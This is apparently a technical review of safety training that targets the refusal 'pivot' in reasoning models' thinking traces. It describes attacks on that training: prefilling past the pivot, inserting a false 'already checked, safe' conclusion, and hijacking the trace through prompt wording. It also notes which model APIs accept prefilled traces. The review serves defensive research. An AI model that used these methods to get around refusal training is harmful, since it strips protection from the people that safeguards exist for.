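# Robustness of pivot-targeted safety training to prefilling and chain-of-thought hijacking

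## Safety decisions in a reasoning trace and three ways to attack them

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, also called a thinking trace, before its final answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. When a request is harmful, the trace often contains a token, phrase or sentence, called the pivot, where the text turns towards refusal or compliance. Some safety training concentrates on the pivot, so that the model reliably writes a safe sentence there. Even if this training works, an attacker can try to bypass it by writing the pivot before the model does, inserting a verdict that the request is safe, or wording the prompt so that the model never writes the safe sentence.

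### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability P(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the request, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is all the output before it. The software around the model picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the output and runs the model again. The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens, so a sentence that a user types into the output enters the calculation in the same way as one the model generated.

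Developers shape these probabilities partly through supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests, pair each with a response they would like to see, and adjust the model's weights to minimise the sum of −log P(y_t | x, y_<t) over the response. This makes each token y_t more probable, given the request x and the preceding tokens y_<t. A reasoning model's response includes a trace, so safety fine-tuning can train the model on whole passages of reasoning that end in a refusal. Each passage follows the opening its writer chose, so the data contain no trace that starts badly and recovers unless the developers deliberately include bad openings.

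Traces tend to have a regular layout. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes how Claude models restate what the user is asking, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for strengthening the pivot, names the opening parts. The query understanding (U) comes first and restates the request. The next sentence is the key sentence (K), which usually indicates how the rest of the trace will go.

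Take an invented case. A user asks how to read a flatmate's private messages without her noticing, and the model writes this trace:

| Part of the trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Query understanding (U) | The user wants to read a flatmate's private messages and does not want her to find out. They live together, so the user may be able to pick up her phone. |
| Key sentence (K) | Wait, she has not agreed to this, and it would be a serious breach of her privacy. |
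| Continuation | I should not explain how to get into her accounts. Something may have gone wrong between the two of them, so I can offer help with that. |

The final answer then declines and offers to help the user plan a conversation with the flatmate.

The two sentences in the first row could also have led to an unsafe key sentence, such as "First, I need to think about how messaging apps store conversations", and the continuation would probably have explained how they do so. Zhou and colleagues give "Hmm, this is concerning." as a typical safe key sentence, and a sentence that starts to gather knowledge about the query as a typical unsafe one. Other methods place the pivot in a fixed phrase at the start of the trace or in a marker at the end of each reasoning step.

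The layout translates into a product of probabilities. Write X for the request, R for the rest of the trace after the key sentence and A for the final answer. The probability of the whole output is then

P(U | X) × P(K | X, U) × P(R | X, U, K) × P(A | X, U, K, R).

Training that targets the key sentence most directly raises the second factor, which is the probability of a safe K given the request and the model's restatement of it. The rest of the output benefits to the extent that a safe K makes a safe continuation more likely. An attacker can therefore intervene at several points, and resisting attacks at each point requires something different from the training.

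### What the attacker controls

In prefilling, the attacker fixes the first tokens of the model's output and the model continues from there. The effect depends on where the fixed text stops. If it covers only the first row of the table above, the model still writes its own key sentence, but after an opening the attacker chose. If it runs through the second row, the attacker has prefilled past the pivot. The factor P(K | X, U) then drops out of the calculation, so it does not matter how likely training had made a safe K. Protection depends instead on the third and fourth factors, that is, on whether the model can return to a refusal after an unsafe turn it did not write.

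Whether a prefill counts as long also depends on the pivot's position. A prefill of twenty tokens may end partway through the query understanding and leave a later key sentence untouched, but it would overwrite a pivot at the start of the trace. A report that a method "resists prefilling" is hard to interpret without the prefill's length and the pivot's position.

A false safety conclusion is inserted text stating that the request has been checked and is acceptable. In the flatmate example, the trace would include a passage stating that a review had already found nothing wrong. An ordinary prefill may contain no such judgement, only a neutral opening or the first words of a compliant reply. A false conclusion supplies the judgement that the safety training was supposed to produce, so the model has to contradict text in its own trace to refuse. The two attacks can overlap, since an attacker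 who prefills past the pivot may put a false conclusion where the key sentence would have been. An experiment that does this changes both who wrote the pivot and what it says, so a high success rate does not by itself show which change made the attack succeed.

In trace hijacking, the attacker writes only the prompt, wording it so that the reasoning moves away from its safety judgement. The model still generates every token of the trace, including the pivot, but all four factors now depend on an altered request X′ instead of X. The pivot training still applies, so the attack tests whether the model produces a safe pivot when the prompt is unlike those in its training data. Anyone who can send the model a message can attempt this, whereas the other attacks require a way to write into the output.

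### The earlier finding on shallow alignment

Prefilling predates reasoning models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied chat models that answer without a reasoning trace and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the output. They called this shallow safety alignment. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and much of its safety depended on those words. When the researchers placed a short refusal phrase at the start of the untuned base model's output, its share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they prefilled the safety-trained models with more and more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%.

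Qi and colleagues blame the training data and the reward. People who write demonstrations rarely write a refusal that begins partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model generates, and once the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, it rarely produces a harmful opening that can be penalized. In support of this account, they trained a model on responses that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and its resistance to several common attacks often improved.

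The experiments used small models that are now old, but later researchers still build on the finding. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out that attackers can override the first tokens and defenders can protect them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for a safety signal in the model's internal states that remains readable deep into the output. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) treats shallowness as a known property and proposes to use it by replacing the fragile refusal phrase with an explicit decision field near the start of the output. Training a pivot is a similar approach applied later in the output, and it is open to the same objection, that an attacker may only have to prefill more text to get past it.

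### Who can write into the output in 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can prefill it, because the software that picks and appends tokens runs on their own machine and the trace is text they can edit. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of such models, whose users can also switch off any external filter.

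Whether a hosted model accepts a prefill depends on the provider. In 2024, Qi and colleagues cited Anthropic's Claude as a proprietary model with a prefilling interface, but Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a prefill, and the others return an error if a request includes one. The older group is shrinking, as Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on its own platforms. In its *Release notes* (2026), Anthropic warned developers that code with a prefill could fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which it launched on October 7, 2026.

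Even where Claude accepts a prefill, the text does not enter a thinking trace. If the request also turns on extended thinking, the interface treats thinking as off, so the response has no trace. Customers can still make up earlier assistant messages, but Anthropic does not count these as prefills because the model starts a new reply after them. This classification treats them as part of the prompt.

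Traces from earlier turns have separate protection. In a long conversation, the customer sends each thinking block back to Anthropic with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic rebuilds the trace from that copy and, where the readable text was omitted, ignores anything the customer has typed in its place. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the copy as a way to verify that Claude generated the block. On some newer models, the interface also checks that nobody has edited the messages before a thinking block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* justifies this check as a measure against distillation (training another model on Claude's reasoning without permission), not jailbreaks. These restrictions keep customers from writing a pivot into Claude's trace, but they don't show how Claude would continue if somebody managed to do it.

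DeepSeek's hosted service is more open and lets customers put words into the trace without running the model locally. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a beta feature that forces the model to begin its answer with text the user supplies. In thinking mode, the user can also supply the chain of thought for that same message. However, DeepSeek checks content on its service and offers an optional stricter review of inputs and outputs, so an attack that succeeds against the bare model might fail against the service.

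The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers a comparable Partial Mode for its Kimi models. The user supplies the text that the reply must start with and, in thinking mode, also passes back the reasoning from the previous turn. Moonshot presents this as a way to set the opening of a reply or to finish one that was cut off. In its instructions, Moonshot describes passing back reasoning that the model has already produced, but does not say whether the service would reject an edited version. Users can therefore control the start of the answer, but it is less certain that they can control the trace.

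### How researchers count success

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers differ in what they count as harmful, so their percentages are not directly comparable, even when they all describe "prefilling". Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful and reported the share that was, calling it the harmfulness rate when there was no attack and the attack success rate when there was one. Zhou and colleagues use the name "harmfulness rate" in both situations and apply a stricter standard. GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts. If 12 of 100 harmful requests drew a 5 and another 20 drew a 4, their rate would be 12%, but counting the 4s as well would make it 32%.

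Attack success rates also depend on what the judge reads. Zhou and colleagues grade the full response, including the trace, on the grounds that the user can see all of it. A trace that spells out harmful details therefore counts against the model even if the model refuses in its final answer. Grading only the answer would count the same output as safe. Success rates also depend on whether the testers fixed their attacks in advance or adapted them to the defended model.

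A model that refuses everything will have a low attack success rate, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues use 250 prompts from the XSTest benchmark that are safe but look borderline, the way a question about killing a computer process does. They report the share of these prompts that the model does not refuse, so a higher number is better, unlike on the attack tests.

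## Training methods that target the pivot

Developers have placed the pivot at the start of the trace, after the restated request, at the end of every reasoning step, and between the trace and the answer. The later the pivot comes, the longer a prefill has to be to overwrite it. If the pivot comes after the whole trace, the model has to write it even when the reasoning before it is unsafe. With a late pivot, however, the trace may already contain harmful details before the model reaches it. The pivot is vulnerable to trace hijacking in every position.

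Most of the experiments use DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, which are small open-weight models trained on R1's output. They comply with many harmful requests, which leaves room for large improvements.

### The start of the trace

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, train a model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. This phrase, the safety primer, is eight tokens long, and the loss on a harmful request covers nothing else. If s₁ to s₈ are the eight tokens and X is the request, training minimises

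−[log P(s₁ | X) + log P(s₂ | X, s₁) + … + log P(s₈ | X, s₁, …, s₇)].

The training example ends there, without a refusal or a closed trace, so whatever follows the primer comes from abilities the model already had. Jeung and colleagues optionally add maths problems with full solutions to preserve reasoning. They trained a 7B model (about seven billion parameters) on 400 harmful prompts alone, and an 8B model on 40 harmful prompts and 40 maths problems. Training the 8B model took 20 steps and 1.5 minutes. SafeChain, which fine-tunes on complete safe traces, took 461.7 minutes on the same model.

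The 8B model's harmfulness score on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 37.3 to 0, though this test used only 60 prompts. On 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, another safety benchmark, harmful outputs fell from 36.2% to 7.7%. The success rate of jailbreak prompts collected from online communities fell from 82.7% to 5.7%. The relative gains were smaller against prefilling and against PAIR, an automated method that rewrites its prompt after each failed attempt. On reasoning benchmarks, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 84.0% on MATH500 but rose from 44.4% to 48.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

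The primer raises the subject of safety without saying whether the request is harmful. Jeung and colleagues compared it with two blunter openings, "I think it's a harmful request" and "I can't answer this question for safety reasons". Both reduced harmful outputs on BeaverTails further than the primer did, to 2.7% and 2.0%. However, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 47.6% with the first and 75.8% with the second, because the models sometimes wrote these phrases in response to harmless problems and stopped there. Because the original primer doesn't judge the request, a model can write it in response to a maths problem and go on to solve the problem, but it can also write it in response to a harmful request and still comply.

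Training places the primer only at the start of a trace, but models also write it later. The 8B model wrote it 0.22 times per sample on MATH500, 1.71 times on StrongReject and more than eight times on prompts produced by PAIR. Jeung and colleagues interpret the repetitions as a response to danger that emerges during the reasoning. If so, the primer could help even when an attacker has overwritten its first occurrence. But they did not measure whether each repetition changed what came next, and longer traces offer more places for the phrase to appear. PAIR still succeeded on more than a quarter of its targets.

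Some of the protection needs no training. In a zero-shot variant, the defender prefills the start of the trace with the primer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This reduced the 8B model's harmful outputs on BeaverTails from 36.2% to 20.7%, a little over half the reduction that training achieved. Placement made a large difference. StrongReject scores were 30.4 points lower for the 7B model and 18.1 points lower for the 8B model with the primer at the start of the trace than with a similar sentence at the end, although the two sentences were worded differently.

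The exact phrase seems to matter less than its position. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced two distilled R1 models to start with safety-related prefixes of one to eight tokens and measured attack success on StrongReject. Without a prefix, the rate was 37.38% for the 8B model and 49.20% for the 7B model. A single token lowered these rates to 4.47% and 20.13%. The full eight-token prefix lowered them less, to 10.54% and 24.60%, and results did not improve steadily as the prefix got longer.

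This led Yang and colleagues to replace the phrase with SafeToken, a single artificial token inserted directly before the model's first output token. They froze the model and used 1,000 training examples to adjust only the new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it (4,096 numbers in the 8B model). With SafeToken, the 8B model's attack success rate on StrongReject fell to 2.2%. When they instead trained the token for the front of the user's prompt, the rate was 41.9%, slightly worse than with no token. SafeToken was less effective on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, where the rate fell only from 50.8% to 23.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts often act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful.

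SAFEPATH's main results do not include an over-refusal test, and later measurements disagree on how much the method increases over-refusal. Yang and colleagues report an XSTest error rate of 74.8% for the 8B model with SAFEPATH, compared with 5.2% for the original. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, used the same base model and found that it refused 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts with SAFEPATH and 4% without it. The metrics may differ, since Yang and colleagues describe theirs as covering both improper refusals and compliance with harmful requests. The SAFEPATH models probably differed too, because WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 0.8% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test and 16.65% in Miao and colleagues', although both used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. If Yang and colleagues' copy was trained more heavily and refused more of everything, that would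 explain both its lower attack success rate and its higher XSTest figure.

### After the restated request

SafeKey's pivot comes later, after the model has restated the request. To check that traces follow this order, Zhou and colleagues annotated 30 responses to harmful requests from the 8B distilled R1 model and 30 from a version fine-tuned on safety reasoning. Every response began by restating the request. A key sentence indicating whether the full response would be safe followed in 86.7% of the original model's responses and in all of the fine-tuned model's. The original model sometimes considered safety early in the trace and complied anyway.

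Zhou and colleagues then took 148 traces of successful jailbreaks against the fine-tuned model, kept only the query understanding from each, and asked a judge whether the original request was safe. GPT-4o was right in 59.9% of cases. The jailbroken model was right in 80.4%, even though it had complied with every prompt. The researchers think the restated request often contained enough information to recognise the danger, and that the model failed to use it when choosing its next sentence. However, all 148 restatements came from successful attacks, so a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The test does not show how often the model would wrongly flag the restatement of a harmless request.

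SafeKey adds two objectives to ordinary fine-tuning, and both require locating the end of the query understanding in each training response. GPT-4o marked this point, and the researchers manually checked the harder cases, which made up less than 10% of the data.

The first objective, the dual-path safety head, works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. A head here is a single linear layer that takes an average of these states and predicts whether the request is safe. One head reads the average over the request X and the query understanding U. Another reads the average over U alone, so that U's representation has to carry a safety signal even if an unfamiliar jailbreak makes X hard to interpret. With y for the true label (0 or 1) and S₁ and S₂ for the probabilities that the heads assign to label 1, the loss is

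L_heads = −Σᵢ 0.5 × [y log Sᵢ + (1 − y) log(1 − Sᵢ)].

If the label is 1, a head that outputs 0.9 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and a head that outputs 0.2 adds about 0.80. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the heads and the language model together, so the model's hidden states change too. The developers then discard the heads and run the model as usual. In a control run, Zhou and colleagues prevented this loss from altering the model, and the heads barely learned to classify requests. The improvement in the full method therefore came from changes to the model's representations.

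Query-mask modelling, the other objective, hides the request and trains the model to write the key sentence from the query understanding alone. With M for the masked request and k_t for the tokens of K, its loss is

L_mask = −Σ_t log P(k_t | M, U, k_<t).

In the flatmate example, the model would have to produce "Wait, she has not agreed to this" after seeing only its own statement that the user wants to read the flatmate's messages in secret. A jailbreak prompt may surround the same request with a long story, but the model's restatement often leaves out most of it. Because masking forces the model to rely on the restatement, it can help only if the restatement reveals the harmful aim.

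The total loss is

L = L_LM + 0.2 × L_heads + 0.2 × L_mask,

where L_LM is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the training responses. Zhou and colleagues add the two new terms only after 60% of training, because adding them earlier interfered with ordinary learning. The data come from STAR-1, a published safety dataset, and consist of 1,000 harmful requests with safety reasoning and 915 harmless requests that discourage over-refusal.

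The table below gives the average harmfulness rate over six safety tests, including a prefilling test and a multi-turn test. It also gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model did not refuse. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

| Model size | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, fine-tuned | Harmfulness, SafeKey | XSTest, original | XSTest, fine-tuned | XSTest, SafeKey |
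|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.9% | 25.6% | 17.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| 8B | 49.5% | 23.2% | 16.3% | 96.8% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| 14B | 36.9% | 17.6% | 11.1% | 97.4% | 87.4% | 83.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the reduction in harmfulness and most of the over-refusal. SafeKey lowers harmfulness by a further 7.1 points on average. The 9.6 points in Zhou and colleagues' abstract come from the four tests least like the training data. On plain harmful requests from StrongReject, fine-tuning alone had brought the harmfulness rate to 2.9% or less, which left little room for improvement. On WildJailbreak, SafeKey reduced the 7B model's rate from 42.0% to 22.4%. Average scores on maths, coding and general knowledge stayed close to the original models'.

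The safety heads alone lowered average harmfulness by about 6.5 points across the three model sizes, whereas query-mask modelling alone lowered it by 1.7. Zhou and colleagues also tried adding extra ordinary loss on the key sentence, at the same weight as query-mask modelling but with the request visible, and this barely improved safety. Most of SafeKey's benefit therefore came from changing how the model represents the request and its restatement before it writes the pivot, rather than from more practice on the key sentence. Safety also depended on which text the heads averaged. It was worst when the first head averaged every token of the response and best with the combination that SafeKey uses.

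PreSafe applies this kind of training to the point before the trace begins. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, observed that distilled R1 models behaved much more safely with their reasoning switched off. They trained a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safe model, such as a reasoning model in that mode. They then used the classifier's refusal probabilities as training targets for a temporary linear head on the reasoning model's representation of the request. They also trained the model to refuse harmful requests without a trace. On StrongReject, the share of requests that the 8B distilled model failed to refuse fell from 52.9% to 7.1%. Because PreSafe acts before the model has restated the request, it depends entirely on recognising the danger in the user's own wording.

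### The end of every step

A single pivot gives the model one planned point at which to reconsider. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to end each reasoning step with a pivot token that labels the step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. A prefill can supply some of these labels, but the model has to write the rest.

The method starts with models that do not yet reason. Zhu and colleagues asked a 70B distilled R1 model to answer requests and label each of its steps, with instructions to change strategy after an unsafe one. A separate safety classifier then corrected the labels. The resulting dataset contains about 52,000 ordinary instructions and 520 harmful ones. Fine-tuning on it teaches the smaller models to reason and to write the labels, and an added loss concentrates on the labels themselves. If t⁺ is the correct pivot token, t⁻ is its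 opposite and Y is the reasoning so far, this contrastive pivot loss is

L_pivot = −log σ[log P(t⁺ | Y, X) − log P(t⁻ | Y, X)],

averaged over the training data. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The expression simplifies to

L_pivot = −log [P(t⁺) / (P(t⁺) + P(t⁻))].

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the opposite label 0.2, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is about 0.29. Cutting the opposite label's probability to 0.02 reduces the loss to about 0.03, even if the correct label stays at 0.6. The loss therefore trains the model to separate the two labels, while the ordinary fine-tuning loss trains it to write a label at all. The opposite of "safe" is clearly "unsafe", but the opposite of "rethink" is less obvious.

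Across six models and three sets of jailbreak prompts, the method lowered attack success by an average of 56 percentage points. To measure what each component contributed, Zhu and colleagues removed the contrastive loss, then also removed the pivot tokens. The table shows attack success on hand-written jailbreak prompts.

| Model | No defence | Reasoning data only | With pivot tokens | With pivot tokens and contrastive loss |
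|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 92% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 66% | 52% | 36% | 17% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 92% | 82% | 49% | 37% |

For Llama and Qwen, learning to reason from safe examples accounted for most of the improvement. Mistral and Vicuna gained far more from the pivot tokens and the contrastive loss. The pattern was less consistent on other attacks, and on one, Llama did slightly better without either component. On XSTest's harmless prompts, Qwen and Mistral remained about as helpful as before, but Llama and Vicuna tended to refuse more.

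A label can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues document one failure in which the model wrote a harmful article about attacking cash machines and marked the passages as safe. They plan to hide from users any steps labelled unsafe, but a filter that relies on the labels would have let this article through.

Chen and colleagues later applied Reasoning-to-Defend to six models that already reasoned. For most of them, it worked well against the same three kinds of jailbreak prompt. But on WildJailbreak, the share of prompts that the models failed to refuse fell clearly only for the 14B distilled model and Qwen3-8B. It hardly changed for the other four, and rose from 59.2% to 61.6% for one of them, the 8B distilled R1 model. The training data may partly explain these weak results, since the harmful examples came from 520 requests in a single benchmark.

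*Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* introduces intervened preference optimisation, which also works on individual steps but adds no labels. It replaces an unsafe step with a safety trigger, a sentence that turns the reasoning back towards safety, and uses the original and corrected versions as a preference pair. In the flatmate example, the unsafe step would be the sentence about how messaging apps store conversations, and the trigger could be "Wait, she has not agreed to this". Training on this pair makes the corrected version more likely relative to the unsafe one, whereas fine-tuning on safe traces never shows the model which continuation to avoid. The correction goes wherever the unsafe step occurs, so the pivot has no fixed position.

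### Between the trace and the answer

Miao and colleagues' method, Safe Trigger, targets the end of the trace, the last possible position before the answer. It trains the model to write a separate safety block there only if the request looks risky. In this block, the model reconsiders the request, checks whether the trace took the risks into account, and gives guidance for the final answer.

The idea came from a test similar to the one with the 148 restatements. Miao and colleagues took requests that had drawn harmful answers, showed the model each request again with its own trace, and asked for a safety assessment. The 8B distilled R1 model identified the risk in 81.97% of cases on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, and in 44.79% on WildJailbreak, where the requests are written as jailbreaks.

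The first training stage uses 10,000 ordinary, 10,000 harmful and 10,000 jailbreak requests. For each risky request, the model writes a trace, then receives the request and trace again with instructions to analyse their safety. The training example combines the original trace with the resulting safety block and new answer. The data can therefore contain an unsafe trace followed by a correction, which chat models' safety training usually lacked.

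A preference stage follows, with 20,000 further jailbreak requests. The model writes four responses to each, and a reward function ranks them. A safe answer with a safety block scores highest, with extra credit if the trace and the block consider safety thoroughly. Next come a safe answer without a block, an unsafe answer with a block, and an unsafe answer without one. Miao and colleagues keep the requests where the best response r⁺ and the worst response r⁻ have sufficiently different rewards, and train with direct preference optimisation:

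L = −log σ(β × [log (π(r⁺ | q) / π_ref(r⁺ | q)) − log (π(r⁻ | q) / π_ref(r⁻ | q))]).

Here q is the request, π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when r⁺ gains probability relative to r⁻, compared with the reference copy. The loss applies to whole responses, so the safety block and the final answer improve together.

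Across four models, Safe Trigger reduced average attack success on harmful requests from 16.22% to 5.70% after the first stage and 3.63% after the second. On jailbreak prompts, the rate fell from 27.21% to 11.71% and then 7.79%. Over-refusal barely changed, from 3.50% to 3.60%. The models wrote the block for nearly all risky requests and hardly ever for ordinary ones. SAFEPATH averaged 19.95% on the same jailbreak tests, although it did slightly better than Safe Trigger on WildJailbreak with the 8B distilled model (16.65% against 17.75%). Safe Trigger had an advantage on this benchmark because its training used thousands of WildJailbreak prompts from outside the test set.

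These rates are hard to compare with SafeKey's. Miao and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, citing evidence that it is accurate on the final answers of reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues rejected it after checking 50 WildJailbreak responses by hand. Of the 19 they considered harmful, Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 and GPT-4o flagged 17. Safe Trigger can also leave an unsafe trace and correct only what follows, so it might score considerably worse under Zhou and colleagues' grading, which covers the trace.

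The methods differ in how they prepare a model for a pivot that an attacker has written. SAFEPATH does not train the model on what follows the pivot. SafeKey trains it on the rest of the trace, but with examples where the pivot was already appropriate. Training examples in Reasoning-to-Defend and Safe Trigger can include a bad passage followed by a recovery.

| Method | Position of the pivot | What the loss touches | What follows the pivot in training |
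|---|---|---|---|
| PreSafe | Before the trace | Representation of the request, plus ordinary fine-tuning | A direct refusal for harmful requests |
| SAFEPATH | Start of the trace | The eight tokens of the primer; full solutions for any added maths problems | Nothing for harmful requests |
| SafeToken | Start of the trace, inserted by software | Ordinary loss on the response, which changes only one embedding | A safe example response |
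| SafeKey | After the restated request | Representations of X and U, the key sentence with X masked, and the full response | The rest of a safe trace and answer |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | End of every step | The full response, with an added loss on the pivot tokens | Further labelled steps, which can correct an unsafe one |
| Intervened preference optimisation | Wherever an unsafe step occurs | Preference between the original and corrected versions | The corrected version serves as the preferred example |
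| Safe Trigger | Between the trace and the answer | Fine-tuning examples with a safety block, then preferences between whole responses | A new answer guided by the safety block |

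## Does the pivot cause the outcome or only signal it?

Training the pivot protects a model only if the pivot influences what the model does next. Zhou and colleagues found through annotation that the safety of the key sentence usually matches that of the full response, but the request could explain both. In the flatmate example, the user's wish for secrecy might make the model likely both to write a safe key sentence and to refuse, without the sentence contributing to the refusal.

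Three claims about the pivot therefore need separate evidence. The weakest is that it predicts the outcome. If K is the key sentence and the model writes the whole trace itself, this means that

P(refusal | K is safe) > P(refusal | K is unsafe).

If nothing more were true, an attacker would gain nothing by overwriting the pivot, and a developer would gain nothing by training it.

A stronger claim is that changing the pivot changes the outcome. Let do(K = k) stand for an experiment that puts the sentence k into the trace, whatever the model would have written. The claim is then

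P(refusal | do(K = safe sentence)) > P(refusal | do(K = unsafe sentence)).

The difference between the two sides is the amount of refusal an attacker can remove by replacing a safe pivot with an unsafe one.

The last claim is that the outcome is not settled until the pivot, so both outcomes are still possible just before it and only one is possible just after. An attacker who writes the pivot would then fully control the outcome. If refusal was already nearly certain before the pivot, the model's internal states favour refusal when the attacker's text begins, which may or may not be enough to overcome that text.

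A pivot can cause the outcome even when earlier text already makes that outcome predictable. Suppose that a restated request makes a safe pivot 95% likely, and that the model always refuses after a safe pivot and always complies after an unsafe one. An observer could predict the refusal before the pivot appeared, but replacing the safe pivot with an unsafe one would still make the model comply.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

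In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether the outcome can be predicted from the very start of the trace. They gave four open-weight reasoning models 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, and 6,750 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict this label from the model's hidden state at the first token of the trace.

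The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With harmful and harmless requests pooled, the hidden-state probe scored between 0.90 and 0.97, while a control probe given only the first word of the trace scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The first word therefore carried little of the information that the probe found in the model's hidden state.

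In probes at earlier positions, the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. Part of this rise may be trivial, since a model processes text from left to right and cannot use words it has not reached. Still, the outcome was predictable even before the restatement that precedes SafeKey's key sentence.

This is evidence only that the signal predicts refusal. Ri and colleagues did not alter the hidden states, so the probe may have picked up something that accompanies refusal without causing it, such as how blatant a request is. A causal test would remove the signal and observe what changes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports such a test on reasoning problems. Removing the direction associated with the model's answer from its hidden states changed whether the answer was correct in up to 38% of cases for a 7B distilled R1 model and 55% for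 a 32B one.

Recognising danger is also different from deciding to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examines verbal "thoughts" read out from a medical language model as it processes a request. For 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse, these thoughts contained a safety concern while the model was still reading. Refusal language appeared in only 5 of the 14 at that stage, but in all 14 once the model was writing. In six other cases, the thoughts contained similar concerns but the model complied. The sample is small, but the result resembles Zhou and colleagues' finding that a jailbroken model could often recognise the danger in its own restatement of the request.

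### When the outcome becomes fixed

To find out how early the trace determines the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut-off point, the model wrote eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that refuse and B is the percentage of the trace retained, the continuation variance is

V(B) = average of 4q(1 − q) over the sampled traces.

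The quantity 4q(1 − q) is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Seven refusals and one compliance give 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. If every answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875 instead of 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. With only 20% of the trace retained, the continuation variance was below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further as more of the trace was retained.

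Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome is mostly set near the start of the reasoning trace. Their measure supports a narrower conclusion, because they cut the trace and made the model answer immediately, without the rest of its reasoning. If the model refused in all eight answers after 20% of a trace and complied in all eight after 100%, the variance would be 0 at both points even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome.

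Other results from the same experiments suggest that reasoning does have some effect. Most of the models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests as they used more of their trace. Turning thinking off changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and the other three models comply more. It did not consistently make any of them better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

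Studies of other tasks show how much the definition of a decision matters. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed to the correct answer to an arithmetic problem only if cutting off the trace at that point, or at any later one, yields that answer. By this standard, commitment came near the end of the trace, even though the model could often give the correct answer immediately after the prompt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a sharp transition on reasoning benchmarks, often within a single step, after which the probability of the final answer barely changed. The position of this transition depended mainly on the model family, and in some configurations up to 87% of the reasoning tokens came after it.

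*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied refusals after the model had finished reasoning. It used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and the 8B distilled R1 model from SafeKey's experiments. For each prompt, a model wrote five reasoning traces and then five answers from each. Answers from the same trace varied much less than answers from different traces. So the outcome was not always fixed when the trace began, although many prompts led to a refusal every time.

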